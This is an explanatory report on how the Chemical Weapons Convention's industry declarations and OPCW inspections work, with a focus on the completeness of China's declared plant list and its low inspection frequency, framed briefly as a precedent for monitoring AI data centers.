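# Chemical weapons inspections of industry in China and other state-led economies, and what they imply for AI data centers

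## What must a country declare about its chemical industry, and who checks it?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), a treaty in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 states parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, administers it through a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat). States that held chemical weapons had to declare and destroy them, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The other main obligation, which has no end date, is for every state party to report on civilian chemical plants that could serve a weapons programme and to admit international inspectors to them. Most inspections now take place at industrial sites, which accounted for 200 of the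 229 inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

China has more declared and inspected chemical plants than any other state, and the Chinese state owns or directs much of the country's heavy industry. How the system has worked there and in other countries with large state-owned sectors is relevant to possible agreements on monitoring advanced AI. Under such an agreement, governments would need some view into AI data centers, the buildings or campuses that hold large numbers of specialised chips for training or running AI models. Like chemical plants, these are commercial sites with secrets to protect, and their equipment can be used for harmless or dangerous purposes.

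### Why civilian plants fall under the treaty

The Convention bans toxic chemicals for use as weapons but leaves most of them legal for other purposes. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that face inspection, explains that states may still make and use toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) for industry, farming, research and medicine. Because these chemicals are "dual-use", finding one in a factory is not evidence of wrongdoing. To tell ordinary production from a weapons programme, someone has to know how much the plant makes each year and what happens to the product, so that changes stand out.

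The UK government says that checking the chemical industry builds confidence among states that the others are complying with the treaty, and may deter a government that is thinking of violating it. Neither aim depends on inspecting every plant, and the OPCW does not try to.

The treaty also covers a large class of factories whose products are on no list, because many plants that never handle a listed chemical have equipment versatile enough to make one.

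### Four categories of plant

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW sets out the criteria in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. They are essentially how useful a chemical is for weapons and how large its peaceful market is. India's National Authority tells companies in *Chemical Industry Inspections* that some entries name a single chemical and others cover a whole family. A firm may therefore need a chemist to work out whether its product is listed. The lists rarely change, and states agreed the first amendments in 2019, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect.

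Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no peaceful use. States once developed most of them as weapons. A country may keep up to one tonne in total for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protective work such as testing gas masks. Every declared production facility is open to inspection. A country does not have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medical purposes.

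Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. A country must declare any plant site that produced, processed or consumed more than a set amount of one in any of the past three years, or that expects to do so next year. Part VII of the Convention's Verification Annex, which governs declarations and inspections, sets that amount at 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for declaration.

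Schedule 3 chemicals could be used in weapons, but industry also makes them in bulk. Only producers have to declare their plant sites, so a company that just buys and uses these chemicals does not. The threshold for declaring a site is 30 tonnes a year, according to Part VIII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on acts.co.za. The UK guide says a site becomes open to inspection at 200 tonnes.

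The remaining category is the "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), a plant site that makes large quantities of unlisted organic chemicals. The treaty calls these products "discrete organic chemicals", roughly meaning identifiable compounds of carbon. Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to list every site that made more than 200 tonnes of them in the previous year. For chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which the treaty calls PSF chemicals, a state must list a site if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single one. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt, so an oil-producing state does not have to list a state refinery that makes only hydrocarbons.

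| Category | The state must declare | Open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production facility, apart from small research and medical laboratories | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
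| OCPF | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one PSF chemical at one plant | Above 200 tonnes in either case |

A routine inspection is a scheduled visit to check a declaration and implies no accusation. If a state suspects another of a breach, the treaty lets it request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. No state has ever done so.

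### One plant's year

As an example of how the cycle runs, an imaginary chemical works has three plants inside one fence. The Convention treats them as a single plant site. In 2025, one plant makes 150 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical for sale to other manufacturers, and the other two together make 900 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals.

Companies report to the OPCW through their National Authority, the government office that each state party sets up to collect declarations from plants, forward them and receive inspectors. In Britain this is a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which draws its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Companies' duty to report comes from national law, so the international system depends on the strength of each state's statutes. The OPCW (2025) tracks those statutes in a yearly report on national implementation, with a separate set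 of measures for states that have declarable plants. According to the OPCW's background paper, 14 of the 24 states that belong to the UN conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction had comprehensive legislation, five had partial legislation and five had none, including two that are outside the Convention.

The company's first deadline comes in the autumn of 2025, when it tells the National Authority that it expects to raise its Schedule 3 output to 250 tonnes in 2026. States must send the OPCW their plans for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites at least 60 days before the year begins. For 2026, the deadline was 1 November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Plans for Schedule 1 facilities are due 90 days before the year begins, and OCPFs need no forecast. Because the company plans to make more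 than 200 tonnes, inspectors can visit its site under the Schedule 3 rules in 2026, even though it made only 150 tonnes the year before.

In the first weeks of 2026 the company adds up what it produced in 2025. The state must file the results by 31 March, 90 days after the year ends. Our works appears in that filing twice, once for its Schedule 3 output and once as an OCPF. The OCPF entry gives the site's name and address, the owner or operator, the main activities, the approximate number of plants making unlisted organic chemicals (two in this case) and a production range ("under 1,000 tonnes"). It does not have to name the chemicals. The UK government warns its companies that inspectors arrive with "little, if any, knowledge" of a site's manufacturing processes, because the state does not declare them.

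The National Authority must declare figures for the country as a whole as well as for individual sites. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it must report the total quantity produced, imported and exported, and break down the imports and exports by partner country, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) copy of Part VIII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A country with no declarable plants may therefore still have something to declare.

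About a quarter of the states that file do so late. In 2024, 76 of 102 met the deadline for declaring past activities, followed by 76 states in 2025 and 72 in 2026. Some delays are trivial, such as Belgium's single day in 2025, but Kuwait submitted its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

Secretariat staff then review the filings. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) explains how to report each type of facility, so that entries from different countries are comparable. States can file through a secure electronic channel, for which 66 states had registered users by the end of 2024. That year, 96.3% of states with OCPFs updated their lists at least in part, and the updates covered 99.5% of all declarable OCPFs.

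The Secretariat's best independent check at this stage is to compare countries' trade figures. If one country declares an export of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, the buyer should declare a matching import. The OPCW calls a mismatch a transfer discrepancy. In the 2023 data, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold did not match. A mismatch can be innocent, as when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the figure is a much better measure of bookkeeping quality than of cheating. The comparison works only for scheduled chemicals. States do not report trade in the unlisted products of OCPFs, the largest category of plant, so the Secretariat has no second country's figures to check those plants' declarations against.

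The review is not a search for missing plants either. A state may ask the Secretariat for help compiling its OCPF list, and under Part IX the two then settle any question about completeness by consultation. Routine inspectors go only to sites that a state has declared, though they do find errors there. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Because of incorrect declarations, three teams also travelled to OCPFs that did not qualify for inspection.

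Once the plant has been declared, it joins the pool from which the Secretariat selects sites for inspection, partly at random. If the plant is selected, the Secretariat notifies the National Authority at least 120 hours before the inspectors arrive. British officials also make preliminary visits to all newly declared Schedule 2 sites above the declaration threshold, and to Schedule 3 sites above the 200-tonne inspection threshold, to explain the procedure and legal duties to managers.

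### The size of the system

At the end of 2024 states had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection.

| Category | Declarable facilities | Open to inspection | States with facilities open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 24 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 31 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 80 |

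These figures come from the OPCW's report on 2024. Its report on 2025 was on the agenda of the annual Conference of the States Parties that opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

OCPFs make up 84% of declared sites, so most of the plants the system covers handle no listed chemical, and these are the plants about which states supply the least information. The world has only 28 facilities for Schedule 1 chemicals, the ones of greatest concern, and no country has more than two. Half of the declared Schedule 2 sites fall below the inspection threshold, because it is ten times the declaration threshold. Only 176 OCPFs fall below their inspection threshold. Under the rules of Part IX, these must be sites that qualified solely because they made a PSF chemical, and that made no more than 200 tonnes of it.

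The number of separate factories is probably somewhat lower than 5,502, because a plant with both Schedule 3 and OCPF production, like the imaginary one, falls under two sets of rules and may be counted twice. More importantly, the table includes only plants that governments have reported. It omits any that a government has overlooked or concealed, and the OPCW publishes no estimate of how many such plants exist. Many of the 113 states parties with no declared facility have hardly any chemical industry, but the table doesn't distinguish them from states that have failed to look for plants they should declare.

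### State-led economies, and what the figures leave out

From here on, "state-led economy" means one in which the state owns or directs much of heavy industry, such as China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia or Viet Nam. The definition is imprecise, since all five have private chemical firms and many market economies have a state-owned chemical company or two.

State ownership could plausibly make declarations more or less reliable. In a market economy, the National Authority is a regulator that collects reports from private companies, some of which are reluctant to report. Where the state owns the plant, the manager who fills in the form, the official who collects it and the diplomat who answers for it in The Hague all work for the state. The government can order its plants to report fully and on time, but it can also order one to leave something out, and there may be no outside shareholder or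 independent court able to object. Comparing state-owned plants with private ones, ideally within the same country, would help show which effect is stronger.

The published record does not allow that comparison, because the OPCW does not break its public figures down below the country level. Its note on filing dates shows, for example, that China submitted its Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF data for 2024 on 21 March 2025, ten days early, and that Viet Nam filed on 29 April, four weeks late. The note does not show which companies delayed the Vietnamese filing or whether the state owned them.

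The declarations themselves come closer to showing who owns a plant. For each OCPF, a state must supply "the name of the owner, company, or enterprise operating it", and it must do the same for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. A state can meet this requirement by naming an operating subsidiary, and the form has no field for whether the shares belong to a ministry, a provincial government or a private investor. Still, an analyst with a company register could use the names and addresses to sort a good part of the list into state-owned and private.

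Few people are able to try. The Secretariat gives the OCPF lists, including names, to any state party that asks, so 193 governments could do this work, but the public has no right to the lists. In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its Deputy Director-General described the bargain behind this, in which states disclose enough to show that they comply and the organisation protects the confidential part. The OPCW applies this strictly. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked it to protect the country's name, and the report on 2024 still uses only "a State Party".

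Some governments publish more about themselves. British ministers must report to Parliament on the system every year, most recently in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. But states choose whether to publish such reports, and each report covers only one country.

Public sources therefore allow comparisons only between whole countries, which differ in many ways besides who owns their factories. China's chemical industry is far larger than Iran's, and its National Authority has had more time to learn the job than those of states that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention late. If China and another state differ in how completely they declare their plants, state ownership is one of several possible explanations, and the country totals cannot separate its effect from the others.

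## How does China declare its chemical plants, and how complete is the result?

China files its declarations on time, and its officials have worked hard to help companies fill them in correctly. It is much harder to find out how many plants the declarations leave out, because the OPCW's yearly statistics are all based on what governments report.

### From the factory to The Hague

The Standing Committee of China's parliament approved ratification of the Convention in 1996. The main implementing law is the Regulations on Administration of Chemicals Subjected to Supervision and Control. *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) says that the government revised these regulations in 2011, the detailed rules under them in 2018 and the list of controlled chemicals in 2020. China has four categories of controlled chemicals, one more than the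 Convention's three schedules. The extra category covers the unlisted organic chemicals that OCPFs make, so a plant that handles no chemicals on the Convention's schedules still answers to the same authorities.

A company needs a permit before it builds a plant for controlled chemicals, and further permits to produce, import or export them. Officials should therefore have a list of permit holders to compare with the list of plants that report. The foreign ministry does not specify how far the permit requirements apply to the fourth category, which contains most of the plants. The comparison would miss a plant built without a permit, because it would be on neither list.

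Once the plant is running, the company reports its figures every year. According to the government's annual report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, companies began filing online, starting with their plans for 2016, and authorities at each level of government manage the entries in the same system. The provinces concerned all have a body for the Convention, and areas with a large chemical industry also have city and county offices. Hong Kong and Macao have their own rules and submit their data through the central government.

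The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the National Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Office, which handles the daily work. The ministry is also responsible for developing Chinese industry. Above it, a joint meeting of 17 government bodies deals with larger questions, such as changes to the law, and coordinates the reception of OPCW inspectors.

The foreign ministry describes penalties only for serious offenses. A 2001 amendment to the criminal law punishes people who endanger the public by illegally making, transporting, storing or spreading toxic substances. The ministry does not give the fine for a firm that files late or leaves out a production line. For an ordinary manufacturer, the risk of losing its permits is probably a stronger threat, because the authorities that supervise its reporting also license its production.

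State-owned and private firms appear to file through the same channel. The 2015 account describes filing by "businesses" and mentions no separate route for the large state groups. In practice, officials may find state-owned firms harder to check. A county office has power over a small private works, but its officials may hesitate to question figures from a large employer such as a local subsidiary of Sinopec, the Beijing-based oil and chemical group owned by the central government.

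### Does state control make the list more complete?

The Chinese government licenses chemical plants, owns many of them and has offices down to county level, so it should be good at collecting declarations. It can withhold a permit from a private firm that refuses to report. In 2016 China carried out special checks on controlled chemicals and set up a mechanism for making such checks routine, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, the annual report of the national implementation office (国家履行《禁止化学武器公约》工作办公室). National officials can use these checks to visit plants that have never filed a declaration, so the number of undeclared plants they found would be better evidence of completeness than any OPCW statistic.

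The drawback is that the Chinese state vouches for its own firms. The foreign ministry says all past inspections have confirmed that China is "strictly fulfilling its obligations", but good results at declared sites are not evidence that the list is complete.

A government may prefer to declare fewer sites even if it has no weapons to hide, because each declared site brings paperwork and perhaps a visit from inspectors. In a position paper on industry verification, the People's Republic of China (2023) asked that reforms place no extra burden on industry and that disputes over inspections disrupt production as little as possible. Local officials whose county depends on its chemical plants have the same interest, and may readily accept a manager's word that output stayed just below the threshold. Regulators in market economies face that temptation too, but their own government is less likely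 to own the company.

State control therefore probably reduces the number of plants that officials don't know about, but it doesn't prevent officials from deliberately leaving a plant out of the declaration.

### What China has declared

In March 2015 China declared 1,425 industrial facilities, made up of 38 Schedule 2 sites, 176 Schedule 3 sites and 1,211 OCPFs. It reported separately on two Schedule 1 facilities, both at its Institute of Chemical Defence. A year later the total was 1,347, or 26% of the 5,220 facilities declared worldwide.

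The newest count, from the foreign ministry's 2023 report, is that China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough to be open to inspection. Those 1,390 made up about 28% of the inspectable sites in all states parties. The 26% figure is a share of all declared facilities, so the two percentages do not show that China's share rose. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, gives no newer total.

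The drop of 78 facilities between 2015 and 2016 may have occurred partly because some plants closed or produced less than the threshold that year. China had also just introduced the online system and asked a research institute, the China National Chemical Information Center, to help companies choose the right product codes, so some firms may have discovered that they had never needed to declare. An outsider who sees only the totals can't tell whether a plant was dropped for one of these reasons or left out by mistake.

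### Late filing and wrong details

A declaration can be late, describe a plant wrongly, conflict with a trading partner's figures or leave a plant out. The OPCW publishes worldwide figures on the first three problems, but not on omitted plants.

| Failure | World figure for 2024 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late filing | 76 of 102 states filed on time | Countries, however many of their plants they list |
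| Wrong details | 108 of 200 industry inspections ended in a request for more information | Sites that states have already declared |
| Mismatched trade | 567 of 807 transfers above the threshold showed discrepancies | Trade between states parties in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals during 2023 |
| Omitted plants | None | Nothing |

Fourteen of the 102 states had nothing to declare and told the OPCW so voluntarily. Of the 88 with plants or trade to report, 68 met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Half of the other 20 filed within a month. In earlier years, the number of late states fell from 48 for the 2003 declarations to eight for 2018, then rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The OPCW's count is lenient, because it treats a whole declaration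 as on time if any part of it meets the deadline.

China does not need that allowance. It submitted every part of its declaration on 28 March 2024, two days before the deadline, and was on time again in 2025 and 2026. Its plans for 2026 reached the OPCW on 31 October 2025, a day before they were due. The foreign ministry claims that China has filed every industry declaration on time since the Convention took effect, and the OPCW's dates confirm this for the last three years. Governments can also file on time without owning their industry. Germany and Japan, where most chemical firms are private, met the same three deadlines for past activities.

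Declarations often contain wrong details, but inspectors seldom treat them as serious. In 2024 the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties", its term for doubts that an inspection leaves open, and 11 inspections raised an issue that needed further attention. These figures cover all countries, so China's error rate could be higher or lower.

China's position paper lists the items that states most often get wrong, based on what the Secretariat's inspectors have found:

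- a site's main activities
- the production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals
- the product group codes, which show what kind of organic chemical an OCPF makes
- the approximate number of plants making unlisted organic chemicals, and of plants making PSF chemicals.

Even a careful manager could make mistakes in these declarations. Ten reactors that share pipework might count as one plant or as several. Capacity could mean what the equipment can make in theory or the most the company has ever made with it. China asked the Secretariat to clarify the criteria, write a guide to declaring main activities, and provide instructions for calculating capacity.

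In 2018 China also compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals. Each entry gives the chemical's names, registry number, formula, structure, main use and product group code, and shows whether it contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. China's National Authority checked the catalogue with the Secretariat and published it in 2019, and anyone can download it for free. China has proposed that the Secretariat build a similar database for all states.

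The catalogue can help prevent missing declarations as well as wrong codes. Suppose a site has a single plant that makes 50 tonnes a year of one organic chemical. The state must declare the site if the chemical contains fluorine, because the threshold for PSF chemicals is 30 tonnes, but not otherwise, because the threshold for other organic chemicals is 200 tonnes. A manager who overlooks the fluorine therefore leaves the whole plant undeclared, and no inspector will visit to correct the mistake. A firm that looks its product up in the catalogue is less likely to make this mistake. But 9,000 entries cannot cover every organic chemical that industry makes, and a manager who doesn't find a product there might wrongly conclude that it need not be declared.

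### Why honest states disagree about trade

The trade figures look far worse. In 2023, 70% of transfers above the declaration threshold showed a discrepancy, and 89 states were involved. The Secretariat pursues a discrepancy for a Schedule 3 chemical only if it is more than 30 tonnes.

Suppose a company sells triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical found in cosmetics and cement additives, to a customer in another country. It ships 60 tonnes in June 2025 and 40 tonnes on 20 December, and the December cargo arrives on 8 January 2026. In the summer of 2025 the company also ships 90 tonnes of a cleaning fluid that is one-quarter triethanolamine, so it contains 22.5 tonnes of the chemical.

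OPCW guidelines let states ignore mixtures that contain 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, and the importing country does so. The exporting country has a stricter law, which is allowed, and counts any mixture above 20%. The two governments declare the following amounts for 2025.

| Shipment | Exporter declares (tonnes) | Importer declares (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| June | 60 | 60 |
| December | 40 | 0 |
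| Cleaning fluid | 22.5 | 0 |
| Total | 122.5 | 60 |

The gap is 62.5 tonnes, which is above the 30-tonne limit, so the Secretariat writes to both governments. The exporting country explains that 40 tonnes were at sea over the new year. Deducting them leaves 22.5 tonnes, so the Secretariat closes the case, although the two countries still count the cleaning fluid differently. If the companies do no other business in 2026, the December cargo causes a second mismatch, because the importer declares 40 tonnes for that year and the exporter declares none. The Secretariat can use the same explanation to clear it.

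Nobody in this example made a mistake or lied, but the first comparison would have looked the same if the importing country had received all 122.5 tonnes and concealed 62.5 of them. To tell the two cases apart, the Secretariat has to ask the governments and rely on their answers.

China argues that most real discrepancies arise in the same way as the imaginary one. According to its position paper, many OPCW meetings have concluded that discrepancies are "not caused by neglect or intentionally false declarations" but by differences in how states compile their trade data. China wants the Secretariat to set out one procedure for collecting the data, with common rules on transit countries and on shipments at the turn of the year.

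The Secretariat's own research partly supports this. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017) reviewed the explanations that states had given for mismatches in the 2015 data. The most common were differences in how countries apply OPCW decisions and collect figures. The accompanying questionnaire shows how much these practices can differ. A National Authority may get its data from manufacturers, traders, customs officers, end users or licences, and may ignore shipments below a certain weight. In some countries, customs officers have no mandate to share what they know.

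Customs codes were part of the problem. Under the international tariff codes of 2012, phosgene shared one code with six other scheduled chemicals, including phosphorus trichloride and thionyl chloride, so an official relying on the code alone could not tell which of them had crossed the border. New codes that distinguish the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals took effect in January 2017, and China reported improvements to its own coding in 2016. Better codes alone have not solved the problem, since most of the larger transfers in the 2023 data still failed to match.

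Other evidence fits China's account less well. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of transfer discrepancies. Officials mistype a figure, confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500" as one and a half when the sender meant one thousand five hundred. Misidentified chemicals are another common cause. Some states count the full weight of a mixture instead of the scheduled chemical in it, and some have not submitted the declaration at all. These are mistakes rather than differences between equally valid national procedures, and some surely amount to the neglect that China rules out.

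The evidence on deliberately false declarations is weaker still. The Secretariat learns the cause of a mismatch mainly from the governments concerned, which choose one from a list on the reply form. The list has no option for a false declaration, and no government would admit to one this way. States that have checked their data, found no error and cannot explain the gap can choose "not identified". The Secretariat's papers therefore make it likely that ordinary paperwork explains most discrepancies, as China says, but they cannot show that it explains all of them.

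Senders' and receivers' declarations agree much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them. States report these transfers individually, whereas they declare only annual totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. Part of the difference must be due to scale, since 29 closely guarded consignments are easier to follow than almost 570,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals traded among 124 states. Still, reporting each shipment of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals would remove some of the ambiguity about dates and destinations in the annual totals.

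### Plants that nobody lists

None of these figures measures how many plants governments fail to declare. The punctuality figure counts countries, so a government that lists half its plants by the deadline counts as on time. Inspectors find wrong details only at sites that governments have declared. Trade data can expose a missing producer only if the producer, or someone it sells to, exports a scheduled chemical, because otherwise the chemical does not appear in another country's figures. The trade comparison does not cover the products of OCPFs at all.

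The high update rate for OCPFs, 99.5% in 2024, has the same limit, because plants that were never listed do not lower it.

The gap follows from how the system divides the work. States are responsible for identifying plants, as the OPCW explains in its background paper for the Middle East conference. The Secretariat can train and advise a National Authority, but each government decides how hard to look.

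The Secretariat notices when a country stops submitting declarations. Eight states that had declared activities for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, and the Secretariat asked them whether they still had anything to declare. It could notice the missing declarations by comparing the two years, but that comparison can't reveal a plant that has never been declared.

Someone with access to a second, independent list of plants could measure omissions fairly cheaply. Suppose an official visits 300 chemical works drawn at random from a register of environmental permits and finds that 200 exceed the Convention's thresholds, of which 170 are on the declared list. The official can then estimate that the list is about 85% complete for works that hold environmental permits. China's authorities could run this check from permit records, as could most governments with a sizeable chemical industry. The Secretariat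 could not, because it would have to visit undeclared works. The method would miss any plant that had stayed off both lists, so it is much better suited to finding careless omissions than deliberate ones.

### Comparing plants with output

Without a check of that kind, an outsider can do a cruder test by comparing China's share of declared sites with its share of the world's chemical industry. The foreign ministry calls China's chemical industry the largest in the world, and estimates by sales value commonly put it at around 40% of the total.

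If China's 1,390 inspectable sites were 28% of the total, other countries had about 3,570, which produce 60% of world output on the assumption above. If Chinese sites were the same average size, China would need about 2,380 to produce its 40%, roughly 1,000 more than it declared.

The shortfall may simply reflect larger Chinese sites. The Convention counts a works as one site whether it makes 250 tonnes a year or 250,000, so a country that builds large complexes will declare fewer sites than one with the same output from scattered small firms. The average Chinese site would only need to produce 1.7 times as much as the average site elsewhere to account for the whole shortfall.

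The two shares do not cover the same industry either. Sales figures include hydrocarbons from refineries and petrochemical plants, and inorganic products such as soda ash and sulfuric acid. Sites that make only these do not count as OCPFs. If China makes a larger share of these products than of other chemicals, it will appear to be declaring too few sites. Prices also distort the comparison, because a tonne of a pharmaceutical ingredient can be worth hundreds of times as much as a tonne of a basic chemical. The comparison also relies on other countries' declarations, which have omissions of their own.

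India shows that this test can easily mislead. It declared 680 facilities in 2023, according to India's National Authority CWC, almost half as many as China, although its chemical industry is only a small fraction of the size. This is probably because India has many small and medium-sized chemical plants that exceed the thresholds, rather than because it declares several times too many plants, as the test would suggest.

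A breakdown by category does not settle whether China's declarations are complete. In 2015 China declared 38 Schedule 2 sites, surprisingly close to India's 36. But demand for individual Schedule 2 chemicals depends on what a country's factories make, and it can change quickly. China's position paper reports that one group of these chemicals, whose use has grown as manufacturers replace older flame retardants, now accounts for 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. China's own count may have changed a lot since 2015.

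Changes within one country over time are somewhat more informative. India's total rose 40%, from 415 in 2007 to 582 in 2009. A chemical industry rarely builds plants that fast, so much of the rise probably came from finding existing plants. If so, India's earlier declarations had omitted a good part of its industry.

China's published totals show no such jump. They rose less than 2%, from 1,425 in 2015 to 1,450 in 2023, while the country's chemical output grew considerably. China may have found nearly all its plants by 2015 and since replaced small works with larger ones, or new plants may have been opening faster than officials add them to the list.

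## How often is a plant inspected, and why is a large country inspected so thinly?

In 2024, 5,072 industrial facilities were open to inspection and inspectors made 200 visits, a rate of about one visit per facility every 25 years. The wait for a plant depends mainly on what it makes and how many other plants its country has declared. The wait is longest in China, because the Convention limits how many Schedule 3 and OCPF sites inspectors may visit in one country each year. At that limit, inspectors would need about 69 years to visit every such site in China once.

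### How the Secretariat chooses sites

The OPCW's figures for 2024 show large differences between the categories.

| Category | Inspections in 2024 | Share of inspectable facilities | Years to visit each one once | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 3% | 37 | 10 |
| OCPF | 137 | 3% | 32 | 8 |

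A Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold receives an initial inspection. The Secretariat then assesses the site's risk to decide how soon to return. Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, it must consider the danger of the chemical, the characteristics of the site, the work done there and the results of earlier visits.

Schedule 3 and OCPF sites are too numerous for that, so the Secretariat uses a computer to select them at random, with some sites weighted more heavily than others. The weighting factors include what the Secretariat knows about the site and the "equitable geographical distribution of inspections". The second factor can greatly affect a site's chances of selection.

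Suppose that one country has 10 sites, another has 990, and the Secretariat can afford 20 inspections a year. If every site has the same chance of inspection, the small country receives one visit every five years on average, and the large one receives all the rest. If each country instead receives 10 inspections a year, inspectors can visit every site in the small country annually, but a site in the large country waits an average of 99 years between visits. Any weighting for geography shifts inspections from the large country towards the small one.

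The Secretariat also adjusts the draw for mixed sites, such as the imaginary works with both Schedule 3 and OCPF production. Once inspectors have visited such a site under either set of rules, it counts as inspected under both, and its chance of selection falls.

### The ceiling of 20 a year

Parts VIII and IX of the Verification Annex cap the number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a country can receive each year. The combined cap is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. The table applies this rule to countries of different sizes.

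| Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5% | Ceiling | Years to visit each site once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 700 | 38 | 20 | 35 |
| 1,387 | 72 | 20 | 69 |

The limit on a country's annual inspections rises with the number of sites it declares, until it reaches 20 inspections at 340 sites. After that the limit stays the same, so each additional site lengthens the average wait between inspections of a given site.

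The last row shows China in 2015, when it declared 176 Schedule 3 sites and 1,211 OCPFs. The percentage rule alone would have allowed 72 inspections. According to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, China received 11 at Schedule 3 sites and nine at OCPFs that year, 20 in total. The following year's chapter, *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, lists seven and 13, again 20 in total.

The figure of 69 years depends on four assumptions: the number of sites stays at 1,387, all of them are large enough to inspect, China receives its full 20 visits every year, and inspectors never return to a site until they have visited all the others. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the Secretariat instead chose 20 sites at random each year, regardless of earlier visits, about 37% would still not have been inspected after 69 years. In practice, many plants would open and close without ever being inspected.

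A Schedule 3 site in China has been more likely to be inspected than an OCPF. In 2015 and 2016 combined, inspectors made 18 visits to China's Schedule 3 sites, or one per site every 20 years, and 22 visits to its OCPFs, or one per site every 110 years. The balance has probably shifted toward OCPFs since then, because inspectors made only ten Schedule 3 visits worldwide in 2024, fewer than in China alone in 2015. Even if all 20 of China's yearly inspections now went to OCPFs, visiting 1,211 of them would take about 60 years.

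The eight-year figure for a country with 40 sites assumes that the country receives its maximum number of inspections, and the OPCW cannot afford to give every country its maximum. Eighty states have facilities open to inspection, so the fixed part of the formula, three visits per state, would alone require 240 visits a year. Inspectors made 147 Schedule 3 and OCPF visits in 2024.

A fairer comparison is between China and the average elsewhere. Suppose China still had 1,387 of the 4,815 inspectable sites in these two categories in 2024 and received its full 20 visits. Each Chinese site would then be inspected about once every 69 years on average. The other 3,428 sites would have shared 127 visits, or about one per site every 27 years, so the average interval in China would be about two and a half times as long.

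A market economy with 1,387 sites would have the same ceiling, because the rule does not depend on state ownership. The negotiators probably didn't have China in mind when they finished the text in 1992, since the largest chemical industries were then in the United States, Japan and Western Europe. The ceiling also does not apply to Schedule 2. In 2015 China had 38 declared Schedule 2 sites and received seven inspections, or 18%. That matches the share of inspectable sites inspected worldwide in 2024, and China's share would be higher if some of the 38 were below the inspection threshold. Inspectors therefore visit the Chinese plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals about as often as similar plants elsewhere. Coverage is thin in the two categories that contain nearly all of China's sites.

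### Why China still has the highest total

China's State Council Information Office says that China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, of which 508 were at civilian industrial facilities. No other state had reached 500. Most of China's other inspections concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there during the Second World War.

A country with 40 sites and five inspections a year would have had 135 inspections over 27 years, about a quarter of China's total, but an average of about three per site. China's 508 inspections would cover only 35% of the 1,450 sites it declared for 2022, even if each had gone to a different site and all those sites were still operating. The true share must be lower because inspectors have revisited Schedule 2 sites and some plants have closed, so at least two-thirds of China's current sites have probably never had an inspection.

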